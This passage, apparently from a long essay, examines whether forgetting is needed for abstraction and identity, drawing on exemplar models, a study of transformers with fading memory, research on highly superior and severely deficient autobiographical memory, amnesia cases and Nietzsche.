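*Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning* (2020) points out that the exponential makes close cases count for much more than distant ones.

Suppose that animals differ only in size. A person remembers two members of category A, of sizes 1 and 2, and two members of category B, of sizes 6 and 7, and now sees an animal of size 3. With c = 1, its summed similarity to A is e^(−2) + e^(−1), or 0.503, and its summed similarity to B is e^(−3) + e^(−4), or 0.068. The probability of A is therefore 0.503/0.571, or about 0.88. The person can classify an animal of a new size sensibly without having forgotten any of the others.

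Forgetting the individual cases would not improve on this. *Recency is sufficient for reconciling categorisation and memory* (2026) compares the exemplar model with a prototype model, in which a new item is judged only by its similarity to a prototype of each category. If the prototypes are the category averages, they lie at 1.5 and 6.5, and the probability of A is again 0.88. Now suppose category A also has an odd member at 9, as the category of birds includes penguins. The average of A moves to 4, and someone who remembers only the averages will give another animal at 9 a 0.08 probability of belonging to A, while someone who remembers the odd member will give it 0.84.

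If c is 10, with the original four cases, the summed similarity of the animal at 3 to category A drops to about 0.00005. Nosofsky's ratio still gives A a probability of almost 1, because the animal is even less similar to B and the ratio allows only those two answers. *A multidimensional-scaling study of images from diverse everyday-object categories* (2026) describes a related model of recognition, in which an item's familiarity is its summed similarity to everything the person has studied. The animal's familiarity was 0.57 when c was 1 and is now 0.00005, so it resembles almost nothing in memory. If we allow the answer "neither" and represent it by adding an illustrative 0.05 to the bottom of the ratio, the probability of A is about 0.81 when c = 1 and about 0.001 when c = 10.

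Funes is in much the same position with the dog at 3:15. Both calculations used the same stored cases and differed only in c, so on this model his defect is in how he measures similarity, not in what he stores.

The full model also gives each dimension an attention weight between 0 and 1. Suppose two sights of the dog match in shape but differ by 1 in viewing angle, and c is still 10. If shape and angle each have a weight of 0.5, their similarity is e^(−5), or about 0.007. If shape has all the weight, their similarity is 1. The angle is still in memory but is disregarded in the comparison. Funes, by contrast, can't leave anything out. His memory of each sight includes even the feeling in his muscles and the temperature.

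The model stores every detail and still generalizes, which refutes the claim that complete storage prevents abstraction but doesn't establish that people classify things this way. *Successful generalization of conceptual knowledge after training to remember specific events* provides some evidence from people. Participants whose training had focused on remembering particular events could still generalize.

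It is less settled how seeing more members of a category affects generalization. Nosofsky's model predicts that people will generalize more broadly, because a new item will have more stored cases to resemble. *Is Generalization General?* (2026) contrasts this with a Bayesian theory that predicts narrower generalization, because a broader category would probably have produced more varied examples by then. Experimenters have found both patterns, and neither theory implies that someone with enough examples will stop generalizing. *Recency is sufficient for reconciling categorisation and memory* argues that recency plays a role, which would bring human categorization somewhat closer to forgetting, although an old case can have less influence and still remain in memory.

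### A language model with a fading memory

Machine learning provides better evidence that forgetting helps. Overfitting is one reason to expect this. Another, from cognitive science, is that children learning a language forget the exact words of a sentence almost at once, so they may have to notice phrases and grammatical patterns to retain anything. In 1993 Jeffrey Elman found that a simple neural network learned an artificial grammar better if he limited its memory at first and gradually relaxed the limit.

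Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, seem to be a counterexample to the idea that abstraction requires forgetting. They learn grammar very well with access to every word in their context windows. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave nine models classic memory tests, and all of them recalled lists of up to 20 digits perfectly, while the human average was 6.88. But transformers also learn from far more text than any child, which might make up for any disadvantage of not forgetting.

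Thamma and Heilbron (2025), in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, therefore trained pairs of small transformers, one with a fading memory and one without. Both models in a pair started from the same random weights and received the same text in the same order. The text was either 10 million words long, roughly what a child hears in the first two to five years, or 100 million, roughly what a child has encountered by the age of 12. Much of it was transcribed speech or material suitable for children.

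To predict the next word, a transformer gives a weight to each earlier word in the window. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which may be parts of words.) Thamma and Heilbron multiplied these weights by a retention factor. It was 1 for the most recent few tokens, which they call an echoic buffer, after the brief sensory memory that lets people retain what they have just heard. Beyond the buffer it was

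retention = 1 − x^(1/(eα))

where x is how far back the token is, as a fraction of the rest of the window, e is about 2.718, and α sets how steeply memory fades. With α = 2, the value in their main tests, retention is about 0.35 a tenth of the way back and 0.12 halfway.

Without the buffer, the fading memory made the models slightly worse. Their loss, a measure of error in predicting text, rose by 0.0073 in one comparison, and they made many spelling mistakes, apparently because they no longer retained the beginnings of words. With a buffer of 10 tokens, the loss fell by 0.0135, and by 0.0207 when the models learned from 100 million words. Thamma and Heilbron also tested whether the models assigned a higher probability to the grammatically acceptable sentence in a pair. Accuracy rose by about 1 percentage point with the smaller body of training text and 2.3 points with the larger. Subject–verb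 agreement was among the areas of grammar that improved, and no area became significantly worse.

The improvement in prediction is small, about as large as the difference made by changing the random starting point. But it appeared consistently across a range of buffer sizes and decay rates, as long as the decay was strong enough, so it is unlikely to be luck.

How this result bears on Funes depends on why a fading memory helped the models. Thamma and Heilbron favour a statistical explanation. Most grammatical dependencies are between nearby words, and a fading memory favours those words from the start, so the models don't have to learn the pattern from limited data. They expect the benefit to shrink at the scale of commercial models, which have enough data to learn the pattern without it, and think that novels or computer code might give different results. They also consider whether losing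 the exact words forces a model to form abstractions. That would be much closer to Borges's idea, but they say their results can't establish it.

The models also differ from Funes in what they forget. The retention factor reduces the influence of earlier words in the passage they are processing, but those words stay in the window. The models keep what training has put into their weights, and on the smaller collection they went through the same text about 200 times.

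In a related experiment that Thamma and Heilbron discuss, Mita and colleagues severely limited models' memory at first, then relaxed the limit until the models could recall everything in the window. The models' grammar improved, mostly late in training, when much of the limit was already gone. If this result holds up, forgetting may help a learner acquire abstractions but would not be part of abstraction itself, because the learner could still use them perfectly well with a complete memory.

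Thamma and Heilbron had also expected that a more human memory might help a model predict how long people take to read each word. Instead, it made the predictions worse, both for 181 people who pressed a button to move through stories and for 10 whose eye movements researchers had tracked as they read newspaper articles. Existing explanations of why better language models sometimes predict reading times badly could not fully account for this. The result is a problem for the assumption that giving an AI system a human limitation will make it more humanlike in general. Similarly, when Wang and colleagues made models answer from at most four short notes, the models' scores became more like people's, but the models did not always forget the same things people did.

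## People who remember nearly every day of their lives

The first modern case of HSAM was Jill Price, known in the early reports as AJ. According to Wired, she came across the web page of James McGaugh, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Irvine, on 5 June 2000 and emailed him about her memory. McGaugh was sceptical but replied 90 minutes later. He and two colleagues, Elizabeth Parker and Larry Cahill, interviewed Price many times over the next five years and published her case in 2006.

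### Jill Price

Price said she could remember every day since she was 14, and many days since she was 11. According to Pierce (2025), *Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory as Reminiscence*, the researchers checked this by naming random dates and comparing her answers with the diaries she had kept at the time, which she said she almost never reread. They also asked her, without warning, for the date of every Easter in the previous 24 years and what she had done on each. Easter was a good test because its date changes each year and, as Scientific American's *The Discovery of Super Memories* mentions, Price is Jewish. In ten minutes she gave 23 correct dates and one that was two days off. When the researchers repeated the test two years later, she got all 24 right and described largely the same events.

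Her other abilities were uneven. Her IQ was in the normal range, and she did well on memory tests that gave the material some structure. But she was below average at learning lists of words and did poorly on tests that required her to form concepts and reason abstractly.

Price had written to McGaugh because she wanted help. A date on television would automatically take her back to that day, and one memory would set off another. "Most have called it a gift but I call it a burden," she wrote. She found that writing events in her diary helped stop them from intruding. Pierce adds that Price's memory gave her structure and comfort.

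Daniel McCartney, an American whom W. D. Henkle described in 1871, may have been an earlier case. When asked about 9 August 1854, McCartney said that it was a Wednesday, that the weather was unusually dry, and that he had helped to bring in Dave Camp's oats. The date was a Wednesday, but Henkle had no way to check whether McCartney had helped with the oats.

### How researchers identify HSAM

Most studies use one or both of the telephone quizzes described in *Behavioral and neuroanatomical investigation of Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)* (LePort, Mattfeld and colleagues, 2012). The Public Events Quiz has 30 questions. In half of them, people must give the date of an event, such as Jimmy Carter winning the Nobel Peace Prize, and in the other half they must name the event that happened on a given date. They must also give the day of the week for each question. People who score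 at least 50 per cent go on to the 10 Dates Quiz, in which a computer picks ten random days since they were 15. For each day they can earn one point for the day of the week, one for a public event within a month of it, and one for something that happened to them. The pass mark is 65 per cent.

Of 115 people who believed they had HSAM, about 40 passed the first quiz. Many of the rest did no better than controls. Thirty-six took the second quiz and 31 passed. Eleven of these, including Price, came to the laboratory for further tests. They had averaged 85 per cent on the 10 Dates Quiz, compared with 8 per cent for controls. They named the right day of the week 97 per cent of the time, while controls did so 15 per cent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. But the eleven produced a personal event for only 71 per cent of the dates, so the popular idea that such people remember every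 day of their lives is an exaggeration.

The quizzes also affect who counts as having HSAM. Someone who remembered every day of their own life but took no interest in the news or the calendar would probably fail the first quiz. A fascination with dates is common among people with HSAM, perhaps partly because of how researchers select them.

By 2012, UC Irvine had assessed more than 500 people and confirmed 33 cases. *Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)*, a systematic review by Talbot, Convertino and colleagues (2024), put the number identified since Price at almost a hundred. HSAM is evidently rare, but these people came forward themselves, so the figures don't show how many others have it.

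### Slower forgetting

The eleven people who visited the laboratory were not especially good at memorizing. After hearing eight word pairs, they remembered 3.4 on average and the controls remembered 3.0, which is not a significant difference. They also did not do significantly better at repeating strings of digits. They were better at putting names to faces and at recalling a short story, perhaps because these tasks are more like everyday life. But when asked about five events from their own past, such as their 18th birthday and their first day at university, they gave an average of 145 details, while controls gave 25. Ten of the eleven made no mistakes in the details that the researchers could check, and the other made one mistake in 33.

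LePort, Stark and colleagues (2016), in *Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory*, studied when this advantage appears. They asked 27 people with HSAM and 20 controls to describe each day of the past week, and then the same seven dates one year and ten years earlier. A month later, they phoned again without warning and asked about the original week.

People with HSAM and controls recalled about the same number of details from the past week. Judging by the midpoints of the study's confidence intervals, people with HSAM recalled about 18 more details from each day than controls after a month, 17 more after a year and 14 more after ten years. They also forgot, losing about 15 details from each day between the first interview and the second. After a month, their memories included a higher proportion of incidental details than the controls' did, while the controls relied more on the gist.

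LePort and colleagues conclude that people with HSAM take in their experiences normally but retain them better. The evidence that they take them in normally is not very strong. Participants had only two minutes to describe each date, and almost all had more to say about the past week than they could fit in, which might have hidden a difference between the groups. The researchers retested five people from each group without the limit and again found no significant difference, but ten people are too few to rule one out.

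### False memories

People with HSAM were about as likely as other people to form false memories in a word-list test, even though they remember more of their lives. In *False memories in highly superior autobiographical memory individuals*, Patihis, Frenda and colleagues (2013) tried this and other ways of producing false memories in 20 people with HSAM and 38 controls. Participants saw 20 lists of 15 related words. People who have read "bed", "rest" and "awake", for example, often think they also read "sleep", even when it wasn't on the list. The HSAM group wrongly recognized 70.3 per cent of such missing words, and the controls 70.8 per cent.

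In another test, participants looked at photographs of two crimes and later read accounts with six false details. People with HSAM then chose the false version 2.65 times on average, compared with 1.92 for controls. However, the groups were about equal in how often they also said they had seen the false detail in the photographs.

The researchers also told participants that there was footage of United 93, one of the planes hijacked on 11 September 2001, crashing in Pennsylvania. No such footage exists, but 20 per cent of the HSAM group and 29 per cent of the controls said they had seen it. When an interviewer explained exactly which footage was meant, 10 per cent of the HSAM group and 18 per cent of the controls still said so. Neither difference between the groups was statistically significant.

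Patihis told National Geographic that the small sample was not very important here, and that it would have been more of a problem if one group had shown no false memories. Even a few cases prove that people with HSAM can have false memories, but such a small sample is weaker evidence that they are as susceptible as everyone else. In the interview, 10 per cent of the HSAM group was only two people.

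These errors are compatible with the accuracy Price and others showed when nobody was misleading them. Patihis and colleagues infer that people with HSAM reconstruct the past as everyone else does, and usually get it right. If so, even someone who can describe a day twenty years ago in detail is reconstructing it rather than replaying a recording.

### Forgetting on request

Another possibility is that people with HSAM remember so much because their ability to forget is impaired. *Altered brain activity during active forgetting in highly superior autobiographical memory* tested this with 12 people with HSAM and 30 controls. In a brain scanner, they saw a series of words, each followed by an instruction to remember or forget it. Five minutes later, they said which words in a new series they had seen before. Both groups recognized fewer of the words they had tried to forget. The reduction was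 10 per cent for people with HSAM and 12 per cent for controls, again not a significant difference.

In the scans, people with HSAM showed more activity in several frontal and parietal regions than the other participants did when a word appeared, before anyone knew whether to remember it. They also showed more activity in regions along the middle of the brain when they successfully forgot a word. The researchers think people with HSAM process whatever they see more thoroughly and then need extra effort to forget it. That may be right, but greater activity in a region doesn't in itself show that a person is making more effort, and the HSAM group was roughly as good at forgetting as everyone else.

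The experiment also didn't test memories of people's own lives, which are what make HSAM unusual. The researchers chose words because people with HSAM have no advantage in remembering them, so both groups could start from the same level. In the 2016 study, though, the groups differed in how much they recalled of their own lives, and only after more than a week. Someone with HSAM could therefore be able to forget a word for five minutes and still be unable to forget an argument from 1994.

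### Possible explanations

Rehearsal is the simplest explanation for HSAM. Recalling something repeatedly, with gaps in between, strengthens the memory, and many people with HSAM do this habitually. One of the eleven reviews what happened on the same date in earlier years before going to sleep. Another recalls as many days as possible from a particular year when stuck in traffic. LePort and colleagues (2016) suggest that such habits strengthen memories unintentionally. They doubt that deliberate practice is responsible, since it would require as much dedication as memory champions give to memorizing decks of cards.

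Memories that come to mind uninvited might have the same effect. Cleary, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *A case of Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)*, report on a woman whose involuntary memories were two standard deviations more frequent than average, but whose performance on standard memory tests was unremarkable. They propose that these intrusions help to consolidate her memories. But it is hard to tell cause from effect, because someone who already remembers thousands of days has more memories that could come to mind in a traffic jam or when a date comes up on television.

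Obsessive traits could explain why people with HSAM rehearse their memories so much. Nine of the eleven reported hoarding, a need for order or an aversion to germs. In the 2016 study, 32 people with HSAM averaged 31.8 on a questionnaire about obsessional symptoms. Patients with obsessive–compulsive disorder scored 33.3 in a study published in 1970, but the similarity may be misleading. The 1970 study used interviews and the 2016 study used an online survey, in which the controls scored 23.2, more than twice as much as the healthy people in 1970. Comparing people with HSAM with one another gives better evidence. Among 19 of them, those with higher obsessional scores gave more consistent accounts after a month, and the scores accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation in consistency.

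But people can have HSAM without obsessive traits. In *Brain activation in highly superior autobiographical memory*, Mazzoni, Clark and colleagues studied someone with HSAM who showed no sign of obsessive–compulsive disorder. Pierce describes another such case, an Italian man known as GC. At 75, GC performed about as well on the screening quizzes as people with HSAM in their early thirties, and at 80 he did only slightly worse on one quiz and slightly better on the other. Talbot and colleagues' review suggests that HSAM does not appear to decline with age as memory normally does, but this idea needs evidence from more people of GC's age.

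Patihis, in *Individual Differences and Correlates of Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory*, found that people with HSAM scored higher than controls on absorption, the tendency to become completely engrossed in an experience, and on fantasy proneness. Within the HSAM group, both traits were associated with better memory. Perhaps people with these traits pay closer attention to events or relive them more fully afterwards. But Patihis also cites a study of people's memories of hearing the O. J. Simpson verdict, in which those higher in absorption became less accurate over time. Patihis found only weak support for the idea that stronger emotions explain HSAM, and none for the idea that people with HSAM sleep longer.

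People with HSAM may also find their memories more easily. Most people organize their past around people, places and periods of life, so a date is a poor cue for them. Someone who recalls nothing from 15 April 2014 might remember taking their brother to the dentist that day once he mentioned it. The memory would have been inaccessible rather than erased, like many of the words that Tulving and Pearlstone's students failed to recall. Tests that ask about dates would therefore exaggerate how much more people with HSAM have stored. Easier retrieval can't be the whole explanation, because they also gave nearly six times as many details as other people about events like their 18th birthday, which everyone can find without knowing the day of the week.

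Brain scans are consistent with a difference in retrieval. Talbot and colleagues reviewed 20 studies and found that people with HSAM show unusually intense activity in the regions that everyone uses to recall their own lives. They did not find that HSAM goes with a distinctive brain structure, although the 2012 study had reported structural differences in nine regions. Such scans cannot establish whether people with HSAM find memories more easily or simply have more of them.

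People can organize this many memories by theme as well as by date. *Teenager with hyperthymesia exhibits extraordinary mental time travel abilities* (Dolan, 2025) describes TL, a 17-year-old French student who keeps her memories in an imagined white room with a low ceiling. The room has separate parts for family, holidays and friends, and her soft toys have labels that record when she got them and from whom. What she learns at school goes into a separate "black memory", which has no layout or emotion and which she has to work to fill. She also imagines a cold room where she goes to calm down and an empty one where she paces and thinks.

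TL scored well above the norm on tests of recalling past events and imagining future ones, and she seems to have some control over which memories she visits. But the researchers did not give her the usual tests of dates and public events, so she may not have HSAM in the same sense as Price. She also acknowledges that some of her memories may come from photographs, family stories or dreams.

### What HSAM shows about the self

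McGaugh says in UC Irvine's *UCI scientists study people who can’t forget* that "our memories are what define us as individuals". This is hard to believe if it means that having more memories gives a person more of an identity, since Price would then have more of one than McGaugh. The view that forgetting is part of human identity suggests instead that people with HSAM should have a weaker or stranger sense of who they are.

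Price's experience is not good evidence for this view, because being unhappy with one's memories is different from lacking an identity. When she complains that she runs her entire life through her head every day, she has no doubt that the life is her own. Her memory may still make it harder to leave an earlier self behind, since Pierce writes that the past is a much larger part of Price's present than it is for most people.

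Her distress is not typical either. The eleven people in the 2012 study, including Price, rated how intrusive their memories were at 3.5 out of 10 on average. They reported little difficulty in staying in the present (2.7) or thinking about the future (2.6). They rated their ability at 8.4 on a scale from negative to positive, though this average could hide one very low rating. If Price had given the lowest possible rating of 1, the other ten would need to average only 9.1 to produce the same result.

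People with HSAM also seem to manage ordinary social life. LePort and colleagues found their participants socially adept and easy to talk to. A review by Talbot and colleagues mentions news reports of a professional violinist, a radio news anchor and an actress with HSAM. It also includes a man with major depression and a woman diagnosed with autism, post-traumatic stress disorder and depression. It is unclear whether unusual memory contributed to any of these conditions.

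Price sounds rather like Funes because she did poorly on tests of abstract reasoning, but other people with HSAM don't share this weakness. UC Irvine's *Scientific Reports on Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory* summarizes a later study of verbal fluency, attention, executive functioning and other abilities, which found that people with HSAM had only modest advantages on a few tests. Moreover, all eleven people in the 2012 study, who could remember thousands of individual days, also knew that the calendar repeats every 28 years. This follows from the seven days of the week and the four-year cycle of leap years, and it is the kind of general rule that Funes couldn't see the point of.

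The evidence that they have an ordinary sense of identity is less direct. None of the 20 studies that Talbot and colleagues reviewed lists identity among its aims. Pierce does discuss identity, and concludes that people with HSAM reminisce like everyone else, only with vastly more memories. This is plausible, but Pierce compared existing research on HSAM with research on reminiscence, and did not ask people with HSAM how their sense of themselves has changed over the years.

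Self-selection makes it hard to know how representative either the contented or the unhappy cases are. Price came forward because she was suffering, whereas some later participants had seen reports about a rare and impressive ability. People whose memories are unbearable may not want to answer questions about them, and people who find their memories unremarkable have no reason to contact a laboratory. Seven of the 20 people in the false-memory experiments had also taken part in earlier published research, so the studies' results are not always independent.

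People with HSAM still forget and misremember, so even a large random sample of them would not show what perfect recall does to a person. They can help to test the weaker claim that a person who remembers much more than usual has a less human kind of identity, and what we know of them counts against it. But someone who thinks that identity requires some forgetting can reply that people with HSAM still forget enough.

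For the same reason, we can learn little from Price's unhappiness about what a perfect memory would be like. Much of her trouble is that memories come to her when she doesn't want them, which is separate from how many she has. Talbot, Gatti and colleagues (2025) hypothesize in *Exploring Inhibitory Control Processes in Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)* that people with HSAM have unusually strong control over which memories enter their minds, and that this protects them from being overwhelmed. If that is right, a person could remember even more than Price does and be less troubled by it.

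## People who cannot relive their past

Some healthy people cannot relive their past at all, the opposite of people with HSAM. If how much people remember helps determine who they are, they should have a weak identity, or at least a very unusual one.

### Severely deficient autobiographical memory

*Severely deficient autobiographical memory (SDAM) in healthy adults* (Palombo, Alain and colleagues, 2015) described the first three cases of SDAM, a lifelong inability to relive past events in otherwise healthy people, and gave the condition its name. Jarrett (2015), in *Some perfectly healthy people can’t remember their own lives*, describes the three as AA, a woman of 52, BB, a man of 40, and CC, a man of 49. All had jobs and normal memory for facts and skills, and none had a history of brain damage. They knew what had happened to them, but one of the researchers says in the University of Toronto's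 *Living in the third person* that it was "as if their past was experienced in the third person".

The three mostly scored normally or better on tests of intelligence and memory, but did poorly at drawing a complex figure from memory. When interviewed about incidents from their lives, they gave significantly fewer first-person details about their teens and youth than 15 people of similar age and education. They did almost as well as the others on recent events, which casts some doubt on the claim that they cannot relive anything. The researchers suggest that this is because they had scored doubtful details as real recollections, and because the three had learned to compensate by studying diaries and photographs. Both explanations are plausible, but if they are right, the interview can't reliably distinguish recollecting an event from knowing a lot about it. The case for SDAM therefore depends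 heavily on what the three said about their own experience. They described their memories from every period as almost completely lacking a first-person perspective, and they also struggled to imagine future events.

Brain measurements provide some independent support. When the three tried to recall their pasts, regions usually involved in doing so, including the medial prefrontal cortex and the precuneus, were less active than in other people. Electrical signals that normally accompany recollection were also missing. The right hippocampus was slightly smaller than in the comparison group, though this could as easily be a result of the condition as a cause. People with developmental amnesia, by contrast, have far less tissue in the areas involved in memory.

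*Gamma phase-synchrony in autobiographical memory* (Fuentemilla, Palombo and Levine, 2018) describes a later, more revealing experiment with AA. Over several months, she recorded spoken accounts of events on the day they happened, along with readings from a book about local neighbourhoods. Eight healthy people did the same. All nine then listened to 30-second extracts while a scanner measured the magnetic fields their brains produced. In the eight healthy people, their own accounts led to more synchronized fast activity across the brain than the readings did. The researchers found no such difference in AA, although her accounts seemed as detailed as the others' and she had rated the events as similarly important. Her recordings were about ten months old on average and theirs about five, but the researchers think this probably didn't affect the result, because healthy adults can vividly recollect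 events from recordings up to three years old.

AA may not have forgotten these events. If the experiences had only been inaccessible, a detailed account in her own voice should have been an excellent cue. Its failure suggests that the parts she would need to relive them were erased or never stored, or that she can't relive what is stored. The experiment doesn't show which, so SDAM is better evidence about how much people need to remember than about the effects of forgetting.

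### Later cases and missing mental images

*Lifelong impairment in episodic re-experiencing* (Conti, Teghil and colleagues, 2023) describes DR, a 53-year-old woman with a master's degree, satisfying relationships and an active life. DR could not recall particular events from a holiday, even with reminders from people close to her. She had developed a method of searching for them by starting from a period of her life and using what she knew about herself to jump from one event to another. Her memory mainly bothered her when she was with other people, as when a friend was astonished that she had forgotten a trip they took together.

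The researchers calculated what share of the details in DR's accounts were specific to the event rather than general facts or repetitions. For childhood and adolescence, her share was significantly lower than that of seven other women. For later periods it did not differ significantly, but a comparison with only seven women is weak evidence that her later memories are normal. Unlike the first three people, she scored within the normal range when drawing the complex figure from memory, so poor visual memory probably doesn't explain every case of SDAM.

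DR also knew less than usual about public events and famous people. People with HSAM tend to know a lot about public events, and Conti and colleagues take this contrast as evidence that the two conditions are opposite ends of a continuum. However, researchers usually count people as having HSAM only if they pass a quiz on public events, so part of the contrast comes from how they choose participants. Palombo and colleagues left open whether SDAM is an extreme of normal variation or something different in kind.

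A case from June 2026 shows that a person can remember little of their past without much trouble in daily life. *Fragments of Self* (Salim, Dickson and Collings, 2026) describes a 60-year-old military veteran who had always had difficulty recalling his life, including his childhood and his military service. He came to a memory clinic only after conflicts with other people made him worry about dementia. He scored 95 out of 100 on a cognitive test. A scan showed what was probably an air-gun pellet beneath his right eye socket, and he could not remember how it got there. Most of what he knew about his past came from family and friends.

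Many people with aphantasia, the absence or near-absence of mental imagery, have similar difficulties. *The role of subjective interoception in autobiographical deficits in aphantasia* (2025) cites one who had almost no memory of their wedding or the births of their children. *Missing images*, a review from the same year, reports that people with aphantasia also recall fewer details of time, place and emotion, and are less confident in what they do recall. This is evidence against the explanation that they remember as much as anyone else but can't picture it. It is unclear how far aphantasia and SDAM overlap. Conti and colleagues wrote in 2023 that nobody had yet formally tested mental imagery in people with SDAM.

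### Self-knowledge after amnesia

People with SDAM have had a lifetime to adapt, whereas people with amnesia after an injury lose episodic memories they once had. The best-known example is K.C., a Canadian who could not recall a single event from his life after a motorcycle accident. Endel Tulving reported in 1993 that K.C. could still judge his own personality accurately, since his ratings of his traits largely agreed with his mother's.

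Klein and Nichols (2012), in *Memory and the Sense of Personal Identity*, cite extensive evidence that other patients with total episodic amnesia can also describe their own traits reliably and accurately. They attribute this to summaries in semantic memory, such as "usually stubborn", which people can consult without recalling any occasion when they were stubborn. But in *Who Are You?*, a study of seven people with severe amnesia, the patients' descriptions of themselves stayed stable over a year while differing from their caregivers' descriptions. The differences shrank when the caregivers rated the patients retrospectively, which suggests that some patients had a steady but outdated picture of themselves.

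A person can also know what they are like without having a sense that they existed in the past. Klein and Nichols describe D.B., who lost his episodic memory after a cardiac arrest. He knew his own traits but was "unaware that he had a past", and could not imagine what his future might be like. H.M. could not form new episodic memories after brain surgery, but he kept a few from his childhood. He did not know whether his parents were alive, but he loved to talk about the guns he had as a boy and seemed to have no doubt that he had been that boy. Klein and Nichols conclude from such cases that episodic memory seems to be essential for a sense of identity over time, though a little of it may be enough.

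SDAM is a problem for this conclusion. Nothing in the published descriptions suggests that AA or DR is unaware of having had a past, even though they say they can't relive it. Perhaps they have slightly more episodic memory than they think, as their results for recent events might indicate. Or perhaps D.B. lacked something besides episodic memory, since the cardiac arrest probably starved his brain of oxygen and may have damaged it in several ways. It will be hard to choose between these explanations until researchers can more reliably tell recollection from detailed knowledge.

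### Memories without an owner

R.B. had the reverse of AA's problem. He was a 43-year-old engineer with a master's degree in physics when a car hit him on his bicycle in 2002. For months afterwards, he could recall scenes from his earlier life, but they did not feel like his. Other people confirmed that the memories were accurate. Remembering a childhood trip to the beach was like "looking at a photo of someone else’s vacation". He could relive studying with friends at MIT, but it felt like something his parents had described from their own college days. The fact that he had a degree from MIT still felt like his.

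This feeling of ownership returned one memory at a time, in no obvious order, and after about eight months all of R.B.'s memories seemed to be his again. While the feeling was missing, he wasn't sad about having to learn to walk again, because he felt as though he was doing so for the first time.

Klein and Nichols infer that the sense of identity in episodic memory has two components, one that supplies the content of a memory and one that marks it as the person's own. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid thought it impossible to remember something without being convinced that one existed at the time. R.B.'s case does not clearly refute this, because he told Klein that intellectually he knew the events had happened to him. He had the conviction and lacked only the feeling. The evidence is also only one man's description of an experience for which there are few ordinary words. But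 if his description is roughly right, a person can have detailed episodic memories without the sense of ownership that is supposed to make them important to identity. R.B. said in interviews from this period that he "definitely" had "no identity problem."

### What makes a patient seem like a different person

Other people also have opinions about whether someone is still the same person. In *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, Strohminger and Nichols (2015) surveyed 248 people, mostly spouses, from online support groups for friends and relatives of patients with neurodegenerative diseases. Of the patients, 114 had Alzheimer's disease and 76 had frontotemporal dementia, which often makes people dishonest, inappropriate or less empathetic. The other 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly affects movement and served as a comparison.

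Participants rated the severity of the patient's symptoms and how much the patient had changed on 64 traits. The analysis used the 15 traits most closely related to morality and the 15 least related to it. Participants also answered four questions about identity, such as whether the patient was "still the same person underneath". On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 meant completely, the average answer was 4.22 for ALS, 3.37 for Alzheimer's and 2.99 for frontotemporal dementia. The three diseases interfered with daily life to a similar degree, so disability alone does not explain these differences.

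Strohminger and Nichols then estimated the effect of each kind of change while holding the others constant. Moral change was by far the strongest predictor of perceived change in identity. One standard deviation more moral change went with 0.73 standard deviations more perceived change in identity. The corresponding figure for language impairment was 0.15, a small effect. Memory loss, depression and changes in non-moral traits had no measurable effect. In The New Republic's *Would You Rather Lose Your Morals or Your Memory?*, Strohminger said that even among Alzheimer's patients, memory loss did not predict how different a patient seemed.

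Participants rated memory loss on a single scale, while the measure of moral change combined 15 ratings. This difference probably doesn't explain the weaker result for memory, because language impairment also had a single scale and showed an effect, while non-moral traits had 15 ratings and didn't. A more serious problem is that the same person judged both the patient's morals and the patient's identity. A woman whose husband has become cruel may say that he is a stranger partly because she is hurt. These judgements also concern characterization more than persistence, since she can say that he is no longer the man she married while knowing that he is still her husband.

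The study also doesn't show whether the patients felt they were the same people. Strohminger and Nichols asked relatives partly because patients with dementia are often unaware of their condition, and because the more memory patients have lost, the harder it is for them to compare the present with the past.

### Doing without episodic memory

These cases make it unlikely that a person needs rich episodic memory to have a self. AA and DR have jobs and relationships, and K.C. knew what he was like. There is much better support for the weaker claim that a person needs at least some memory, since even the patients with the most severe amnesia knew facts about themselves, which is a form of semantic memory.

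Those who defend memory's importance can reply that something else does what episodic memory normally does. The veteran relied on his family and friends, AA on her knowledge of facts and on records, and DR on a mental index of her life. Klein and Nichols suggest that knowledge of one's own traits may be the basis for the sense of continuing to exist. They cite a patient who was aware of each thought and perception for about a second before the next replaced it, but still felt that he was a continuing person.

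This is a good explanation of how such people manage, but accepting it means giving up the main point. If facts, relatives and diaries can do the same job as episodic memory, then episodic memory is not constitutive of a self, and is more like the chess players' lamp than the rule for bishops. The defender could rightly reply that the substitutes are inferior in some ways. A man who knows his childhood only through his family has no memories of his own to check their account against, but having worse evidence about his past doesn't make him less of a person.

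The same evidence counts against the idea that identity depends on how much a person remembers or forgets. People with HSAM recall far more of their lives than most people, those with SDAM relive almost nothing, and both seem to have recognizably human selves. This leaves little support for the claim that forgetting is part of what makes a human identity, but does not refute it. Both groups still forget, so neither can be used to test whether a self needs some forgetting.

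## Forgetting as a condition of action in Nietzsche, Ricoeur and later philosophy

Some philosophers defend forgetting because they think nobody could act without it, a claim that studies of unusual memories don't address. If they are right, a being that forgot nothing could hardly live a human life, whatever sense of itself it had.

### Life and the unhistorical

The best-known version of this argument comes from the German philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche, in *On the Use and Abuse of History for Life* (1874; Ian Johnston's translation, 2010), the second of his *Untimely Meditations*. The essay begins with a man watching a grazing herd, who asks one of the animals why it never talks about its happiness. The animal wants to answer that it always forgets what it was going to say, but it forgets this answer too. The man envies the animal because for him a past moment "comes back again as a ghost"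 and disturbs a later one.

Nietzsche then imagines a person who cannot forget anything. Such a person would see change everywhere, stop believing in his own existence and finally hardly dare to lift a finger. This paralysis does not follow from perfect recall alone. Someone who remembers a friend at twenty, thirty and forty has evidence that the friend changed, but also that it was the same friend throughout. Nietzsche has to assume that all the memories come to mind at once.

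Nietzsche's description of a man gripped by passion for a woman or a great idea is more convincing. The man feels blind when he looks back, and much that he used to value means nothing to him. Nietzsche writes that he "forgets most things in order to do one thing." He admits that this condition is unjust, ungrateful to the past and deaf to warnings, but he thinks that every deed, just or unjust, comes out of it, and that no artist ever finished a picture without it. This is a plausible account of single-mindedness, but it doesn't show that the man has lost any knowledge. A man in love who owes money still knows that he owes it, and would recall the debt if his creditor asked for payment.

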